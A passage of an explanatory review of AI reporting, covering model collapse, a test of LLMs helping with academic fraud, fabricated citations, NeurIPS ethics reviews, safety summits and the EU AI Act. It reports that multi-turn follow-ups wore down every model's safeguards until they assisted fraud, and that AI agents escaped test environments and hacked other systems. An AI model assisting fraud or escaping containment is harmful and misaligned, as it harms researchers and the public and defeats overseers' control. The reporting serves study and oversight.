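The decline happens because each model is trained on only a finite sample of what the previous one could produce. Rare cases may be missing from that sample, and the new model then cannot learn them. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

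A normal distribution, or bell curve, is simple enough to follow through the whole process. Take a curve with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 and draw *n* = 100 values from it. Fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. Then draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Because that mean sits in the middle of the sample, the values lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean, and the fitted curve comes out slightly too narrow. On average, each fit keeps (*n* − 1)/*n* of the variance, here 99%, so that after *k* rounds

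expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*

After 100 rounds this is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

Statisticians routinely correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, but the correction does not prevent collapse. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that with the correction, the expected variance stays constant because a few runs have very large variances, but the variance in any one run still shrinks towards zero. They also show that collapse takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to *n*, so it is slow for large samples. Words disappear in a similar way. By their formula, a word that occurs ten times in a large original text has about an 82% chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with about 16% for a word that occurs once.

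These calculations assume that each generation's data replace the previous generation's, but old web pages mostly remain when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, had compared replacing data with accumulating it three months before the Nature paper. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both. The models' errors increased with each generation when the stories were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated. Giving the replacement models purely synthetic collections as large as the accumulated ones slowed the decline but did not stop it. The researchers found similar results with models that generate molecular structures. An image model's errors, however, still rose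 slowly under accumulation, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

Accumulating data also makes a large difference to the bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if all the earlier values stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/*n* of the original. For the 100 values above, it stays at or above 98% after any number of rounds, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. If every new batch also contains some fixed share of real data, however small, the fitted curve eventually approaches the true one, though this can take a very long time. Halving the squared error in the mean takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each new batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much when 99% is.

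Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions. But they also construct cases outside those assumptions in which the second model may already fail, even though the first is excellent and all the original data remain in the training set. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

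Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, and *Strong Model Collapse* also counts any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser's team, which included Schaeffer, considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gibney's report as part of the prominent coverage, and argue that popular predictions of useless future models assume conditions that do not occur in practice. They expect models to lose some rare data, which could harm minority groups in particular, but say that nobody yet knows how much or how quickly.

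Synthetic data can even be useful. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 LLMs at Meta on different mixtures of synthetic and ordinary data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbooks written entirely by an LLM worked much worse, and models trained on mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The study covered only one generation, so it cannot show what happens after ten. R1 also learned partly from its own earlier solutions, but only from correct ones, a check missing from the experiments that end in collapse.

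The Nature paper's claim about "indiscriminate" use of model-generated content has held up, but not as a forecast for AI models in general, because developers keep their old data and select what they add.

### Academic fraud

On 3 March 2026 Gibney reported on the deliberate misuse of LLMs, in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*. Alexander Alemi, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, a Cornell University physicist who founded the preprint repository arXiv, had tested 13 LLMs. arXiv has received a flood of submissions in recent years, and the two wanted to know how easily someone could get an LLM to create papers for it. They found that people could use every model to commit fraud or produce junk science. The results appeared on Alemi's website in January without peer review.

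The test had five classes of request, ranked by how malicious they were. In the mildest, a curious amateur wanted somewhere to post ideas about physics. In the worst, the user openly asked for help with fraud, such as inventing results or damaging a competitor's reputation. Another LLM assessed how far the replies had helped.

The models did much better when asked only once, and GPT-5 refused or redirected every such request. In longer exchanges, where the user kept the conversation going with simple replies such as asking to hear more, every model eventually helped with at least some requests, either by complying fully or by giving information the user could act on. A safety test that asked each question only once would therefore have missed GPT-5's failures in longer exchanges. Anthropic's Claude models resisted repeated requests best, while xAI's Grok models and early versions of OpenAI's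 GPT did worst. Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist at the University of Surrey, told Gibney that the main lesson for developers was how easily users can get round the safeguards, especially in models designed to seem agreeable.

The ranking of the companies is less secure than the finding about longer exchanges. Alemi works for Anthropic, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, did most of the work of designing and running the test. The report states both facts and says that Claude came out best, but quotes nobody on whether Anthropic's involvement might explain the result. Claude Code may, for example, have written requests of a kind that Claude had been trained to refuse. The LLM used as the judge, which the report does not identify, may also have applied a standard for what counts as helping that suited some models better than others. Neither possibility shows that the ranking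 is wrong. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the test with requests written by people or by a rival's model, and have human experts grade a sample of the replies. Bias in Claude's favour would not explain why Claude also gave way in the end, or why GPT-5 did so much worse in conversation than on single requests.

Claude also did better in Anthropic's own test, which was no more independent. The company ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but used a stricter criterion, measuring how often a model generated content that someone could use fraudulently. Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and Grok-3 more than 30%. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's newest model at the time, while Grok-3 was an older model from xAI, which already had Grok-4. Gibney asked Anthropic whether Claude would keep its lead now that the company was weakening a core safety pledge, but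 received no reply.

Willingness to help in a test does not reveal how much fraud reaches journals. Fabricated references, which cite papers that do not exist, are one trace that researchers can count. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who published it as a letter in The Lancet. Among 97.1 million references that they could verify, they identified 4,406 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The rate rose quickly:

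| Year of publication | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 2026 (first seven weeks) | 1 in 277 |

The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, called the findings serious but noted that the team had used AI to tell fabricated references from badly formatted ones and had published few details of the method. The team had validated the method on 500 records.

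Most of these cases probably result from carelessness. In 91% of the affected papers, only one or two references were false, and Topaz thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who did not check an AI tool's output. In one extreme case, 18 of a paper's 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors are responsible for all of it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the false references are central to its conclusions, and would correct the rest. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers fabricated references the easy part of the problem, because AI tools also produce inaccurate or biased citations of real papers, which are much harder to detect. When Topaz's team did its audit in February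 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers it identified.

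## Ethics reviews, safety summits and the EU's AI law

On 26 July 2018, Gibney reported on a proposal to make AI researchers consider possible harm before their papers appeared (listed in Currier, 2018, *The ethics of computer science*). The computer scientist Brent Hecht wanted peer reviewers to expect an account of a study's bad consequences as well as its good ones. According to Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018), Hecht and colleagues considered the gap between researchers' positive view of their own work and reality "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse". In a speech that July, Hecht compared computer scientists who ignored the problem to people in the oil and tobacco industries, who could tell their grandchildren only that they had been doing their jobs.

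### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Gibney returned to the subject on 24 January 2020 with a report on NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. The summary of Gibney (2020), *The battle for ethical AI at the world's biggest machine-learning conference*, describes a field troubled by bias and possible harm to society, in which it was unclear who should watch for these problems. NeurIPS soon gave that job to authors and reviewers. From that year, authors had to include a broader-impact statement on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Those whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply.

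Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that a poor statement alone could not get a paper rejected, but reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, it went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached them. The conference rejected four of these papers and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic data set.

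Nature covered the first year's results in December 2020. An extract at the Center for Genetics and Society quotes Jack Poulson, founder of an industry watchdog, who saw value "even in getting people to think about these things".

Others thought the exercise was political. Domingos (2020), in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*, described algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias" and the new rules as an attempt by activists to take back control of decisions. This is a weak argument, since a model trained on people's past decisions can learn their prejudices. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2021), in *The Ethics Board*, accepted that a conference might properly reject work that broke professional ethics or relied on biased data, but saw a fine line between that and rejecting papers because reviewers disliked the results or the questions.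 The chairs' account did not settle the matter, because it gave no details of the four rejected papers.

Many researchers found the task a nuisance. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one replied. Most of those who had submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed that it had played no part in the decision. This was a small sample of volunteers, but the conference could have addressed some of their practical complaints, for instance by providing examples, which 92% said would have helped.

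Prunkl and colleagues doubted whether computer scientists were the right people to ask. They argued that nobody would expect an ethicist to add a section on whether a definition of fairness was computationally feasible. They also cited an experiment in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory accidents, and did not discuss future effects on society. In interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". Those who did consider larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

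*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and authors effectively opted out in about 10% of papers. Opting out was most common in theory papers (25%) and least common in papers on the social aspects of machine learning (1%). Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, a crude measure that agrees with what other researchers found by reading a sample. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. The requirement therefore left room for serious discussion, but gave authors who were not already inclined to take it seriously little reason to do so.

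NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. In 2021 it introduced a checklist that included whether authors had discussed negative effects on society. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found such discussions in only 32.9% of that year's papers. The researchers read 231 of these closely. Authors often attributed possible harm to malicious users or bad data, which were outside their control. About 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2.2% had put one into practice.

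### What the ethics reviews changed

The ethics review, by contrast, grew in 2021 to cover every flagged paper, whatever its technical merit. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference rejected one on ethical grounds and accepted eight on conditions, which the authors met. Common problems included data sets that their own creators had withdrawn, and information about people collected without their consent.

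Reviewers disagreed widely about which papers to flag. That year NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two committees as an experiment. Reviewers flagged 23 papers in one set of copies and 22 in the other, but only three papers were flagged in both. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict, but whether a paper received a flag still depended largely on who read it. Some reviewers flagged papers merely for presenting their results badly. When two specialist ethics reviewers assessed the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem.

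The difficulty persisted despite more guidance. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main part of the conference that year, and that the ethics chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. Many of the flags came without an explanation. Papers presenting new data sets gave more cause for concern. Of the 81 flagged, 31 had confirmed problems, and in four cases these were severe enough for the chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

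A flag also tends to come too late to influence the research. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, made this objection to conference rules in general and proposed a review board that would start work early in a project, before researchers had settled on their data and methods. Five years later, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, measured how much authors changed once a conference had turned them down. They studied ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, because it publishes its reviews of rejected papers. They found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared elsewhere:

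| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that addressed the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly to the wording | 153 | 34% |
| To methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. The study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. It also cannot show that the flag caused the changes in the 17%. But every author complied in the eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS, and that contrast suggests ethics review works best when publication depends on it. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper.

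NeurIPS has kept the review mainly advisory. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says the process is not disciplinary or punitive and that papers are rejected only in rare cases of gross violation. NeurIPS also still uses the checklist, which *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) calls long and tedious and argues makes ethics look like bureaucracy. A similar checklist for language research has had limited success. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined papers from a 2025 conference and found that more than half of authors did not consider the potential risks of their work.

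### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Conferences can influence only the work that researchers send them, and companies need not publish their most advanced models. Governments took up the problem at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Nature's report on that week emphasised public supercomputers, which would be of more immediate use to scientists. *The world's week on AI safety*, a notice of the report that does not name its writer, was published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It quotes CSET's Helen Toner, who said that AI systems had improved over the previous five years through scaling up, "But that's expensive." Both the United States and the UK planned to give researchers cloud access to powerful computers.

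On the summit's first day, the UK announced £300 million for its AI Research Resource, three times the amount in that year's budget, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. The money was for two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Academics without access to such machines have to rely largely on companies for evidence about the largest models, so access matters for safety as well as for science.

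The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's main document, the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to work together to identify the risks of the most advanced ("frontier") AI and to develop their own policies according to those risks. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes their agreement to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The Declaration did not limit what companies could build or set any penalties. The UK government also commissioned the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the state of the science.

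The UK's new AI Safety Institute was to test frontier models before and after their release. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had beforehand named dangers including biochemical weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and, in the least likely but most extreme case, a complete loss of human control, according to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*. Testing before release requires a company's cooperation, and Sunak announced that AI laboratories would give governments early access, but TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) noted that he gave few details.

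Opinions of the summit differed. The US commerce secretary used her opening remarks to announce an American safety institute, which ITPro considered a domestic agenda at odds with the international theme. Peta Masters, in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* judged that the meeting had moved the world forward on AI safety. The early-access promise was probably the most important result, but it was voluntary.

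Before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of experts warned that governments were still not doing enough. The University of Oxford (2024) reported their estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These promises were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, although each company chose its own threshold.

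Safety then became less prominent at the summits. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and the UK declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. That month the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused mainly on economic development and wider access to the technology. Bletchley's practical legacy is the institute and Bengio's scientific reports, which continued as the summits moved on to other subjects.

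### The EU AI Act

The European Union chose legislation. Gibney (2024), *What the EU's tough AI law means for research and ChatGPT*, appeared on 29 February 2024, five months before the AI Act came into force. The Act regulates most AI systems according to what people use them for:

| Level of risk | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping | Banned |
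| High | Sorting job applicants; marking exams; assessing credit | Risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be told that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No special duties |

This scheme does not suit LLMs, because the same model can be used to write a poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

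The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate the figure as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, gives 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. R1's further training added comparatively little, so R1 probably falls below the line too, despite its strong test results. A count of operations is easy to check, but efficient training makes it a poor guide to ability. The Act allows for this: the European Commission can place a model below the threshold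 in the stricter class, and a provider above it can argue that its model does not belong there.

Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. A provider that releases the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open licence does not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. The law does not require providers to release the training data itself, so a model can qualify even if it would lose points in the openness ranking that Gibney reported on in 2024.

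The law has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use, but not testing in real-world conditions. Wernick and Meding argued in 2025 that the law still applies to more research than scientists assume. The wording makes this plausible, because "sole purpose" is a strict condition. A university group that develops a diagnostic program for a study and then lets a hospital use it on patients can no longer rely on the first exemption. The second exemption doesn't cover a trial of a high-risk system on the public, even if the trial's only aim is to learn whether the system works.

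In 2026 the exemption became important for a different kind of research, AI companies' tests of their own models. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argued that the law did not cover such testing because of the research exemption, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

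The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model not yet available outside the company, since the second exemption is meant to let developers test products before selling them. The exception for real-world testing does not clearly defeat the argument. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an agent that breaks out of a simulation was not meant to be outside it. But the people whose systems it hacks are affected just as much. The argument is much weaker for a model already on sale, because its provider's duties to manage systemic risk and report serious incidents still apply when the company runs another test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.
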